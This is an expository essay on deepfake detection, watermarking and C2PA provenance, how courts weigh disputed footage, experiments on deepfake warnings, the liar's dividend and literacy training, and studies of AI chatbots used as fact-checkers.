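A detector looks for traces of forgery in the file itself. Its developers train a neural network to distinguish videos they know are authentic from videos they know are fake. The network then scores each new video based on its frames and sometimes its sound, and the detector flags any video that scores above a threshold the developers chose. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more authentic videos.

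Some older detectors each check for one flaw. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) mentions unnatural blinking, distorted irises and a pulse that doesn't match across the body. Forgers corrected the blinking soon after researchers published the test. Neural networks that find their own cues are harder to evade, but they usually can't show a user which cues they used.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company adds to whatever its own tools produce. In Google DeepMind's SynthID, one neural network makes changes to an image's pixels that are too small for people to notice, and a second network detects the pattern. Google trains the two together on cropped, compressed and recoloured copies so that the pattern survives common edits. SynthID also has versions for video, audio and text. Finding the mark is strong evidence that Google's tools made or altered the file.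 But someone may have used those tools only to sharpen an authentic photograph, or could have run a genuine picture through them to discredit it.

A provenance record is signed data that travels with a file and says where it came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group. It works as follows:

1. The camera or editing program writes down facts such as the device, the time and any edits.
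2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content of the file.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret key, and attaches a certificate that says whose key it is.
4. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed entry that refers to the earlier one.
5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and checks whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

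These tools answer different questions, and most of their results support less than users are likely to assume.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the video | Forgery is likelier than before | Whether this is a false alarm |
| Detector doesn't flag it | Forgery is less likely than before | Fakes from newer generators; real footage with a false caption |
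| Watermark found | That company's tools made or altered the file | How much they altered |
| No watermark found | Very little | Fakes from other companies' tools; erased marks |
| Provenance record valid | The named signer signed this file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether someone staged the scene or described it falsely |
| Provenance record fails the check | Something changed after signing, or the signer is not on the trusted list | Whether the change was innocent |
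| No provenance record | Very little | Nearly everything |

A missing provenance record is only weak evidence of forgery. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of authentic videos of some kind carry a record and no fakes do. A record is then missing from 95% of the authentic videos and all of the fakes, so its absence multiplies the odds of forgery by only about 1.05. Its absence could be stronger evidence if nearly every camera signed its files and every platform kept the signatures. Similarly, if a news agency signs everything it publishes, an unsigned clip with its logo deserves suspicion.

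Complete provenance records for footage from war zones are still far off. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a study of the International Criminal Court, Dashti (2026) notes that witnesses and journalists there film on ordinary devices and that messaging apps may strip out provenance data. A court that insisted on a perfect history would exclude much genuine evidence. A hash that investigators compute when they collect a file also doesn't show that the file was authentic to begin with, because a wholly synthetic video can have a perfect storage record from the moment someone uploaded it.

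By late 2026 the public can use some of these tools directly. Google lets people upload an image or video to its Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. A free website, Content Credentials Verify, displays a file's provenance record using the C2PA specification, which reached version 2.4 in April. But no public tool covers everything, and a chatbot that comments on shadows and hands uses none of these methods unless its developer has connected it to them.

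Some governments have also passed labeling laws. China has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content since September 2025. Its platforms must also distinguish between content that is AI-generated according to its metadata, content that may be AI-generated according to its uploader, and content that the platform only suspects is AI-generated. California's AI Transparency Act, which has a start date of August 2, 2026, requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that recognises their own output. The European Union's AI Act set the same date for requiring people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Forgers will ignore these laws, and can use models that add no marks. Labels therefore help most with the large amount of synthetic material that nobody is trying hard to pass off as real.

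### False alarms when fakes are rare

How far to believe a detector's flag depends on how common fakes are, not just on the detector's accuracy. For example, a detector might catch 80% of fakes and flag 5% of authentic videos. If 1% of 10,000 videos are fake, it flags 80 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 authentic videos, so about 86% of its flags are wrong. If half of the videos are fake, it flags 4,000 fakes and 250 authentic videos, so only about 6% of its flags are wrong.

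| Share of videos that are fake | Flagged videos that are authentic | Unflagged videos that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 36% | 2% |
| 50% | 6% | 17% |

A platform that scans every upload is probably near the top of the table. Harris (2024), in *AI or Your Lying Eyes*, warns that because authentic videos vastly outnumber deepfakes, even a tiny false-alarm rate would mislabel a great many of them. In the top row, a detector that catches 80% of the fakes would have to flag fewer than one authentic video in 1,000 to keep the share of wrong flags to 10%.

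An assistant that gets mostly doubtful videos may see a higher share of fakes, which makes a flag more likely to be right and a clean result less likely to be. But the assistant can't determine that share exactly, and it probably changes from one news event to the next.

The 5% is also an average. Dashti points out that detectors raise more false alarms on videos that were compressed, resized or filmed in difficult conditions. Footage from a bombed street may be all three. If the false alarm rate for such footage is 20%, a fifth of the flags are wrong even when half of the videos are fake. A second detector may not help much, since one trained on similar examples will tend to misclassify the same videos.

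When a detection tool flags a video, the assistant should tell the user that the tool also flags some authentic videos, more often when they are heavily compressed. It should then look for evidence outside the file instead of concluding from the flag that the video is fake.

### Harris's case against relying on detectors

Harris argues that detectors can't solve the problem of deepfakes, partly because they raise false alarms and partly because detection is an arms race. A detector can find only flaws like those in its training examples, so it may miss newer fakes and lend them false credibility. Diamantis and colleagues expect forgers to win, because forgers can use each new detector to train a better generator.

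The claim that forgers will permanently defeat detectors is a forecast, and a company can make it harder to train against its detector by keeping the detector private. But the argument does show that a detector's accuracy figure should come with a date and the names of the generators it covers. The argument applies less to provenance records, which don't depend on finding flaws in a recording. To get a false recording past those, forgers would have to steal a key, trick a camera or film a screen.

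Harris also worries about the material that detectors leave unlabeled, and cites a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues. Warnings on some false headlines made people rate the unmarked headlines as more accurate, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Some of that increase can be reasonable. If 10% of videos are fake and the detector has checked them all, the chance that an unflagged one is authentic rises from 90% to about 98%.

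Trusting an item more because it has no label is a mistake when the labeling tool never examined it, or when it misleads in a way the tool can't detect, such as an old clip with a new date. A user who sees no label can't tell these cases apart. An assistant that answers one question at a time has room to say which applies: "We checked this and found nothing", "We haven't checked this", or "This check can't show when the video was filmed".

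Detectors also help only if users trust them. Harris observes that Americans' trust in the technology sector has fallen since 2017, and expects people to resist a verdict that embarrasses their own political side. The problem would be worst if people could no longer tell a deepfake from an authentic video by looking, because they would then have to accept an opaque machine's verdict over what they see.

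This objection also applies to provenance records, because somebody has to decide which certificates to trust. Harris allows that a flag can still help people who don't defer to it, if it makes them look again. An assistant can do more by pointing to things users can check for themselves, such as a second camera angle or a statement from someone who was there. Users then need to trust the assistant less, though they still rely on it to have chosen the evidence fairly.

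Harris's most original objection is that relying on deepfake detectors may weaken people's confidence in their own senses. People have formed many of their firmest beliefs by watching video of distant events. Someone who accepts that they need a detector has to accept that trusting what they saw was unsafe, and may come to doubt their own judgment more generally. Doctors also defer to diagnostic software, but their training can teach them how it works and when it fails. Most users of a deepfake detector will get no such training.

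The objection seems about half right. If people can't distinguish fakes by eye, losing confidence in their eyes improves their calibration, and the forgeries caused the problem, not the detector. But the doubt ought to stay specific. Users who learn that they can't tell by eye whether a face is real have no reason to doubt their ability to judge whether a story makes sense or which sources have been reliable before. Harris similarly concludes that people exercise their independence when they choose trustworthy sources. A design that only returns "real" or "fake" gives them little practice at choosing sources.

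### How courts handle disputed footage

Courts have had to judge forgeable evidence for centuries. In US federal courts, Rule 901 requires the party offering a recording to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. The jury can still decide that the recording deserves little weight.

Diamantis and colleagues argue that this system could cope even with "deepest fakes," which nobody can distinguish from authentic media in any respect. Spoken testimony has always been easy to falsify, and courts deal with it by letting each side attack the other's evidence and by giving jurors context. Judges have so far been skeptical of defendants who merely suggest that a video might be a deepfake. In a 2024 New York case, the court gave disputed videos great weight because there was clear evidence that they were reliable. A Virginia appeals court noted in 2023 that nothing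 in the case before it called the video into question.

The article's September 2024 search found no reported US case in which a court had identified a deepfake among the evidence, though fakes may have gone unnoticed. A year later a California judge threw out a civil case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video as witness testimony.

Dashti proposes a three-stage procedure for the International Criminal Court. The party that offers a video first gives a basic account of where it came from. An opponent who wants closer scrutiny must then give a specific reason to doubt that video, because the general possibility of AI forgery applies to almost every file. If the reason is good enough, the judges order a review proportionate to the stakes. The accused never has to prove that the video is fake, and the prosecution still has to prove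 guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The requirement to give a specific reason exists partly because objecting to a recording is much easier than examining it. Saying "that could be AI" takes seconds, while a forensic examination may require the original device, platform records and paid experts. If every objection triggered a full examination, rich parties could hold up authentic evidence by objecting to it. But poorer parties could not afford to challenge a forgery if the court required proof of it before examining the recording.

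In the review, detector results and provenance records count as context and don't decide the matter. Dashti wants judges to consider them together with the original source, weather data, satellite pictures, witnesses, and the place and time that investigators can work out from the image. Likelihood ratios show why this works. Suppose an allegation has a 10% chance of being true, and footage with a ratio of 10 raises that to 53%. If satellite images of the damage have a ratio of 20 and an eyewitness has a ratio of 5, all three raise it to about 99%. Without the footage, the other two would raise it to about 92%. These figures are invented, and multiplying the ratios is correct only if the three sources are independent.

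Unlike a court, an assistant can't order anyone to hand over an original file or cross-examine the person who made the recording, and its user may want an answer within a minute. But it can apply Dashti's threshold. With the video of Netanyahu in the café, the odd pixels around the coffee cup justified a closer look, while "AI can fake anything now" would have been no reason to doubt that particular clip.

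## Experiments on deepfake exposure, warnings and media literacy tips

Viewers at home may find it harder than a judge does to disregard the remark that AI can fake anything now, and experiments have measured how much such remarks affect them. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) report two online experiments from 2020 in which some Americans read a warning directly above a political video. The warning described computer scientists' growing concern about deepfakes, which could convincingly show people saying things they had never said, but gave no information about the video itself.

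The first experiment had 1,396 participants and used a recording of an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half the participants saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. They rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a fake, from −3 to +3. The warning raised the average rating of the deepfake by 0.5 points (0.3 standard deviations) and that of the real recording by 0.73 points (0.5 standard deviations). Viewers couldn't tell the two apart with or without the warning.

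The second experiment used authentic footage from 2002, in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the clip was likely to surprise them. The warning raised the share who thought it was a deepfake from 24% to 35%, and the average rating by 0.26 points (0.2 standard deviations). The warning also reduced the share who accepted that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

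The warning shifted response bias without improving discernment. This shift could be rational for people who can't spot deepfakes by eye, though political deepfakes were rare enough in 2020 to justify only a little doubt. Placing the warning directly above a video may also have misled people into thinking it was about that video, because people don't expect a platform to put warnings on clips at random.

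Ternovski and colleagues point out that people usually learn about deepfakes from the news, perhaps long before they see a doubtful clip, and the effect might have faded by then. But an assistant that answers a question about a clip and adds that AI can fake videos gives this reminder at the same point as the experimenters did, so the result probably applies better to that assistant than to a newspaper article.

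### Doubt after seeing deepfakes

In an earlier experiment in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed a large British sample versions of a deepfake in which the comedian Jordan Peele impersonated Barack Obama. Only 4.1% of the sample had seen the video before, although it was famous. More viewers were uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less.

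Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, studied what happens when people find out that a deepfake has deceived them. They gave 951 Germans an authentic or a fake item as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and measured attitudes before and after revealing which it was. Among people who had received a fake, the credibility of media fell in all three formats. Among people who had received an authentic item, it didn't fall, but their confidence in their own ability to tell real from fake did.

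The loss of self-confidence may just be better calibration, but seeing media as less credible is harder to defend if it extends to outlets that had no part in the deception.

Disclosing that videos are AI-made doesn't seem to prevent viewers from doubting authentic ones they see later. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, divided 100 people into two groups. One first watched videos clearly disclosed as AI-made, and the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. The group that had started with AI videos doubted the later ones more and was less confident in its judgments. This is one small study, and a viewer who has just seen several AI videos has some reason to expect another. Still, the result raises a concern about labeling laws in China, California and the European Union, which treat disclosure as the remedy,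 because a label can stop someone from believing a fake but leave them more doubtful about the next authentic video.

In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) investigated what makes people doubt the video in front of them. In three experiments in 2023, 1,053 Americans watched an educational video about viruses. In one experiment, the researchers laid a faint, drifting copy of the picture over the original, which made it unpleasant to watch but not deceptive. Its credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale, though a milder version of the filter made no clear difference in the next experiment. In the last experiment, a deepfaked face and voice together reduced credibility from 6.2 to 5.6, while neither alone reduced it reliably. Authentic footage may therefore lose some credibility just because it looks bad, as phone footage from a war zone often does.

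In the last experiment, fewer than half of the people who saw the unaltered video said it was unaltered. 14% thought someone had digitally altered it, and another 39% didn't know. But the same group gave it an average of 6.2 out of 7 for being accurate, authentic and believable. Many people evidently won't say a recording is unaltered when a researcher asks about tampering, yet still believe what they learned from it.

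### Politicians who call authentic evidence fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely claiming that real scandals are fake. They ran five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In three experiments everyone read about the remark, and in the other two some people watched the video of it instead. Some participants then read an invented reply in which the politician dismissed the report as false or the video as a deepfake. In one version the politician stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and in the other the politician blamed political opponents.

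Both replies increased support for the politician when they responded to written reports. Compared with silence, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to about 33%. Support rose among independents and supporters of the other party as well as among the politician's own side.

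The replies mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests showed a dividend, of 0.14 standard deviations, for the reply that attacked opponents in November 2022. The same reply had shown no dividend in February 2021. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, which could explain the change. But the later experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited participants through a different platform.

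It isn't even clear how much of the liar's dividend against written reports comes from modern worries about misinformation. Schiff and colleagues also compared the appeal to uncertainty with a plain denial. The appeal did better by only 0.06 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment can't show whether liars always gained about this much from denials or whether plain denials work better now because people distrust the news.

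The politician's replies raised support partly for reasons other than doubt about the story. In the experiment with the clearest question, the share who believed the politician really made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. Earlier experiments with vaguer questions found no consistent fall in belief, but support for the politician still rose. Some voters may like a politician who fights back. Trust in the media was no lower after a false claim than after silence, though 0.12 standard deviations lower than after an apology.

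Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a large liar's dividend for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, authentic footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants were asked to imagine seeing the clip on social media with the claim that the speaker was drunk, and then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 each after the apology, a gap of about one standard deviation. The deepfake claim also made participants more likely to think that the video was manipulated, by about a point on another seven-point scale, but had no effect on their trust in the media.

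No group saw the politician stay silent, so part of the gap may be damage from the apology. Apologising for being drunk at work confirms the worst reading of the clip. Schiff and colleagues found that political support was only 0.10 standard deviations higher after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but they used written reports and did not measure leadership ability. Familiarity may also matter. Grohmann and colleagues picked politicians whom Germans were unlikely to know, whereas half of the earlier videos were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what they have encountered before.

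Doubt about the footage accounted for only about a sixth of the gap in leadership ratings. Even after reading the speaker's own admission in the apology, people gave one of the two videos an average manipulation rating of 4.1, where 4 meant "undecided".

On balance, a false claim of forgery helps someone counter a written report, and it can help against a video if viewers don't know the person shown. It is uncertain whether it helps against video of a well-known person, and the American evidence predates most of the recent improvement in video generators. An assistant can at least tell users that a denial barely changes the odds that footage is authentic, because guilty and innocent politicians both issue denials.

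### Fact-checks and literacy tips

Two studies found that deepfakes were no more effective than some other fakes, so neither justifies a special warning about AI forgery that makes people believe authentic video less. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, Barari, Lucas and Munger found that deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative sample of Americans that made-up scandals were real, but the same stories were as convincing in text headlines or audio. Dan (2025) got a different result for text in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake scandal videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes didn't. However, videos made with ordinary editing did as much harm as deepfakes.

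Correcting a particular fake seems safer than warning about fakes in general, but it may not undo the harm to the victim's reputation. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes experiments that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters. Most viewers found it hard to believe, and a point-by-point fact-check made them believe it even less. Their opinion of Pelosi still fell, and the fact-check didn't restore it. A media literacy warning before the video had almost no effect. However, Dan concludes that journalistic fact-checks can reduce the reputational harm, so the evidence on that point conflicts.

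Corrections can also make people doubt things that are true. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues reported experiments with more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all lowered belief in both false and true claims.

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, set out to avoid that side effect. They assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five kinds of brief training or to none:

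- written tips on five kinds of error in AI images, such as merged fingers or impossible shadows
- the same tips, each with an AI image that showed the error
- a timed game in which players clicked on the error in each of those images
- ten rounds of guessing "real" or "fake" with immediate feedback, half of them with real photographs
- a paragraph on how AI learns to make images

Everyone then judged 15 new images, ten of them fake. Untrained people spotted 61% of the fakes. Written tips raised that to 69% and illustrated tips to 74%, while the other three kinds of training made no reliable difference. The researchers then published their hypotheses and analysis plan before repeating the experiment with 600 new people. Both kinds of tips worked again, and this time the game did too, at least for spotting fakes.

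Geissler and colleagues' results don't quite establish their conclusion that the training didn't make people more skeptical of real images. In the main study, acceptance of real images was 80% with illustrated tips and 84% without training. The statistical test was consistent with anything from a nine-point drop to a one-point rise, so it couldn't rule out that the tips reduced acceptance. In the repeat study, the illustrated tips had no measurable effect on acceptance (83% in both groups), but the game reduced it from 83% to 75%.

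Discernment (d′) and response bias (c) separate these results more clearly. The values below are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average acceptance rates.

| Training | d′, main study | c, main study | d′, repeat | c, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | −0.35 | 1.45 | −0.24 |
| Written tips | 1.44 | −0.23 | 1.59 | +0.04 |
| Illustrated tips | 1.49 | −0.09 | 1.84 | −0.04 |
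| Game | 1.30 | −0.24 | 1.43 | +0.05 |
| Practice with feedback | 1.26 | −0.38 | 1.54 | −0.27 |
| How AI makes images | 1.37 | −0.31 | 1.43 | −0.14 |

A rise in c is not always a loss, because c rises whenever people reject more fakes, even if they accept as many real images as before. The illustrated tips had this effect in the repeat study, where d′ also rose considerably. The game had a worse result in that study because players rejected more real images as well as more fakes, and their discernment did not change.

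### Why some remedies only make people more suspicious

A remedy can improve discernment only if it points people to something that differs between real and fake items. A warning that deepfakes exist applies equally to real and fake videos, so in the signal detection model it can only move the threshold for how plausible an item must seem before people accept it. A tip to look for merged fingers makes fakes with that flaw seem less plausible without affecting most real photographs, so it moves the bell curves for real and fake items further apart.

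Some of the tips that Geissler and colleagues used do better than others on this test. One was to look for hands with six fingers, which few real photographs show. But they also told people to suspect images that look too perfect or resemble a magazine photo, and many authentic pictures were taken for magazines.

Tips also go out of date. The researchers made several of their example images with DALL-E 3, a generator from 2023. As newer generators stop making the errors the tips describe, the tips become less useful for spotting fakes. People who have learned to hunt for errors will still find oddities in real footage, as viewers of Netanyahu's café video did, so a tip that once improved discernment then works like a general warning.

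The images people practise on probably matter too. Geissler and colleagues discuss earlier research by Chen and colleagues, who repeatedly trained people to spot synthetic faces. The training made people call more faces synthetic, including real ones, and Chen and colleagues suspected this was because it contained no real faces. Every image in the game was also fake, with an error to find. Practice with feedback, the only training that included real photographs, didn't make people more suspicious in either study. The lack of real images can't be the whole explanation, because the illustrated tips used the same fake images as the game and did improve discernment. Practice with feedback also didn't clearly help people spot fakes, perhaps because ten rounds without any explanation are too few to learn from.

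None of these experiments both explained the errors in fakes and showed authentic pictures that look wrong, with the reason they look wrong. An assistant could easily do both. For example, when it explains why a face in a deepfake flickers, it could also show an authentic clip in which compression causes a similar effect.

### Limits of the experiments

Most of these effects were measured within minutes, and the few follow-ups suggest that they fade. In the main study by Geissler and colleagues, the advantage of the illustrated tips was no longer statistically clear after two weeks (68% of fakes spotted, against 64% without training), though it lasted in the repeat study (78% against 69%). In the experiments Petrova describes, the damage to politicians had largely gone within a week. Fading makes tips less useful, but it may also limit the harm done by unwarranted doubt. A warning that makes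 someone distrust a real video for ten minutes does little harm unless the warnings keep coming, as they do on a platform that attaches one to every clip.

The experiments also record what people say, and calling something fake in a survey has no consequences for the person answering. Geissler and colleagues came slightly closer to measuring behavior by asking whether people would share each image. People given illustrated tips were willing to share 6% of the images they had correctly identified as fake, compared with 15% for people without training. But that difference had disappeared two weeks later and didn't recur in the repeat study. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) measured behavior more directly by tracking the eyes of 40 people while they watched real and AI-generated videos, either normally or to detect the fakes. But eye tracking can't show whether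 a doubtful viewer would ignore an evacuation video or vote differently.

Test sets contain far more fakes than most people encounter. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), half of the 36 clips were AI-made, and participants didn't know the proportion. In the study by Geissler and colleagues, two thirds of the images were fake. Such a high share of fakes makes suspicion look less harmful than it is in everyday life, because there are fewer real items to wrongly doubt.

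In the main study, the illustrated tips led people to accept 13 fewer of every 100 fakes, but also 4 fewer of every 100 real images. If those figures are right, the tips reduce total mistakes only where more than about 24% of images are fake. In a feed where 10% are fake, people would make 1.3 fewer mistakes about fakes and 3.6 more about real images for every 100 images they saw. In the repeat study, acceptance of real images hardly changed, so by its figures the tips would help at almost any proportion of fakes. Whether the tips are worth giving therefore depends on their small effect on acceptance of real images, which neither study measured precisely.

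The doubt that Ternovski and colleagues produced was "blanket" only in the sense that their warning affected the authentic recording at least as much as the deepfake. It was far from total. After the warning, about a third of viewers thought the Romney clip was a deepfake, a quarter thought it wasn't, and the rest took no side.

The experiments mostly show a modest increase in suspicion that people apply too widely. Untrained people in the studies by Geissler and colleagues accepted more than four fifths of the real images, and Schiff and colleagues found that false denials worked less well against video than against text. General trust in the media persisted after a false deepfake claim in both sets of liar's dividend experiments. Some people outside the laboratory may believe nothing they see, but a brief warning in a survey doesn't make many participants that distrustful.

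### Raising belief in reliable news

Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis suggests that people already lean slightly toward doubting true news. If so, it might be better to reduce that doubt than to reduce their belief in false news. Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued for this in 2022 with a simulation in which simulated people receive a mixture of reliable and false news. A score rises whenever someone accepts a reliable item and falls whenever someone accepts a false one. The simulation then compares the effect of making people accept more reliable news with the effect of making them accept less false news.

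Suppose 5 of every 100 news items are false, and people accept 60% of the reliable items and 30% of the false ones. They accept 57 reliable items and 1.5 false ones, and subtracting the second number from the first gives a score of 55.5. Eliminating all false belief would raise the score to 57. Raising acceptance of reliable items from 60% to 62% would add 1.9 and raise it to 57.4. The second change has a larger effect because there are many more reliable items than false ones.

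The result depends heavily on the proportion of false items. If 20 of the 100 were false, the perfect remedy would add 6 points to the score, while the two-point rise in acceptance would add only 1.6. The score also gives every item equal weight, and the comparison leaves out how hard each remedy is to achieve. Raising acceptance of reliable news by making people accept everything would be useless.

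Some evidence suggests that tips can do better than that. In a 2024 experiment with about 3,900 Americans, Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Hoes compared the usual tips on spotting false news with tips on recognising reliable news, and with a mixture of both. All three improved discernment. The tips on reliable news raised acceptance of true headlines, the usual tips lowered acceptance of false ones, and the mixture did both. The differences between the three were small, but the tips on reliable news raised trust in traditional media the most. It is therefore worth an assistant pointing out, for example, that three agencies filmed an event from different angles, even when the user only asked what might be wrong with the video.

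## Experiments on assistants that tell users what is true or false

An assistant can tell users whether an item is true or false instead of giving them tips for judging it themselves. Many people already ask for this. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

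### The case for verdicts

Supporters of AI verdicts can point to speed and coverage. Grok usually answers within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that Grok had answered questions about in early 2026. Community Notes, the X programme in which volunteers write and rate corrections, displayed a note on only 3.3% of them.

An assistant can also tell people that something they doubt is true, which other systems rarely do. X doesn't display notes that vouch for a post, and only 11% of PolitiFact's fact-checks reach a verdict of True or Mostly True. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it called 51.4% of them true. (Those are Grok's own judgments, so the real share may differ. In a sample, a Perplexity model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.)

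In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

The best evidence that AI can weaken firmly held false beliefs comes from conversations about conspiracy theories, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand first tested in 2024. Their 2026 paper, *Just the Facts*, reports two experiments that repeated the test with 2,193 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a GPT model instructed to argue against it. Average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first experiment and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second, where a chat about an unrelated topic lowered it by only 1.4 points. In the second experiment, 23% of the people who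 started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

The method works even when few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran similar dialogues within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. The dialogues reduced belief in a conspiracy by about 7 points more than an irrelevant chat did, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts. Evidence that the effects last is mixed. Two months later, participants in the Trump experiment were less inclined to suspect hidden truths behind a second attempt on Trump's life, but the Kirk dialogues had no clear effect on beliefs about a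 later mass shooting.

These dialogues include arguments as well as a verdict, so they don't isolate the effect of the verdict. The researchers also told the model which side to take, whereas an assistant in ordinary use has to work out which side is right.

### An early test with ChatGPT 3.5

For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 in March 2023 whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true. Half of them were true, and the model couldn't search the web. It was good at recognising the false headlines but very bad at recognising the true ones.

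| ChatGPT's answer | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The experiment had 2,159 American participants. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw no fact-checks, some always saw ChatGPT's, some could click to see ChatGPT's, and some saw fact-checks written by people. DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment as the percentage of true headlines a person believed minus the percentage of false ones.

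People who always saw ChatGPT's answers scored 4.5 points lower on discernment than people who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. This average includes two harmful effects. Belief fell by 12.8 points for true headlines that ChatGPT had called false and rose by 9.1 points for false headlines it was unsure about. Its answers raised people's willingness to share by 11.1 points for the three true headlines it got right, but they had a similar effect for the false headlines it was unsure about.

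The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. DeVerna and colleagues added this part of the experiment in 2024, a year after the rest. The comparison with ChatGPT favours the humans, because their verdicts were always right and they also told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a later reanalysis, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as an error. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether people learn more from humans than from an equally accurate AI.

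Optional checks were no better. People who chose to see ChatGPT's answer were 29 points more likely to believe the false headlines it had correctly called false than people who chose not to look. They may have looked mainly when they already believed a headline and then ignored the verdict, so this result doesn't show that the answers misled them.

### Whether people trust a human checker more

ChatGPT's checks could also have failed because participants knew they came from an AI. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the source in an experiment with 291 Americans. Some participants saw social media posts labeled as checked by an AI, and others saw posts labeled as checked by human fact-checkers. The checker cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no explanation for marking a post false.

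People trusted an AI fact-checker about as much as a human one, according to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*. Some assumptions about machines, such as that they are objective and precise, raised trust in the AI, while others, such as that they lack human judgment, lowered it. The experiment had only about 145 people per fact-checker, so it could have missed a small difference in trust.

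Users understood the checker that cited evidence better than the one that pointed to wording, but citing evidence made them more likely to think an algorithm lacks the judgment for the job. A designer who measured only trust might therefore drop the explanation users understood best. Since the experiment measured trust in the checker, it can't show whether any approach helped people accept good verdicts and reject bad ones.

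A brand can matter more than the general label "AI". When Renault and colleagues told participants that a fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded differently, but there was no such split for Perplexity.

### What newer models change

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web with 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each with a chatbot, and rated it again. One chatbot drew on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones, but the choice of outlets made little difference to how much people's trust changed. The chatbots correctly judged 80% to 91% of the headlines, depending on the chatbot and whether the headline was true.

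| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correct verdict | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, correct verdict | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot called it true. At that rate, a chatbot that always gave a clear verdict would have to judge roughly half of the true headlines correctly to raise average trust in them. GPT-5.1 did much better than that. ChatGPT 3.5 had given clear verdicts on seven true headlines and got only three right, which helps explain why the two experiments had such different results.

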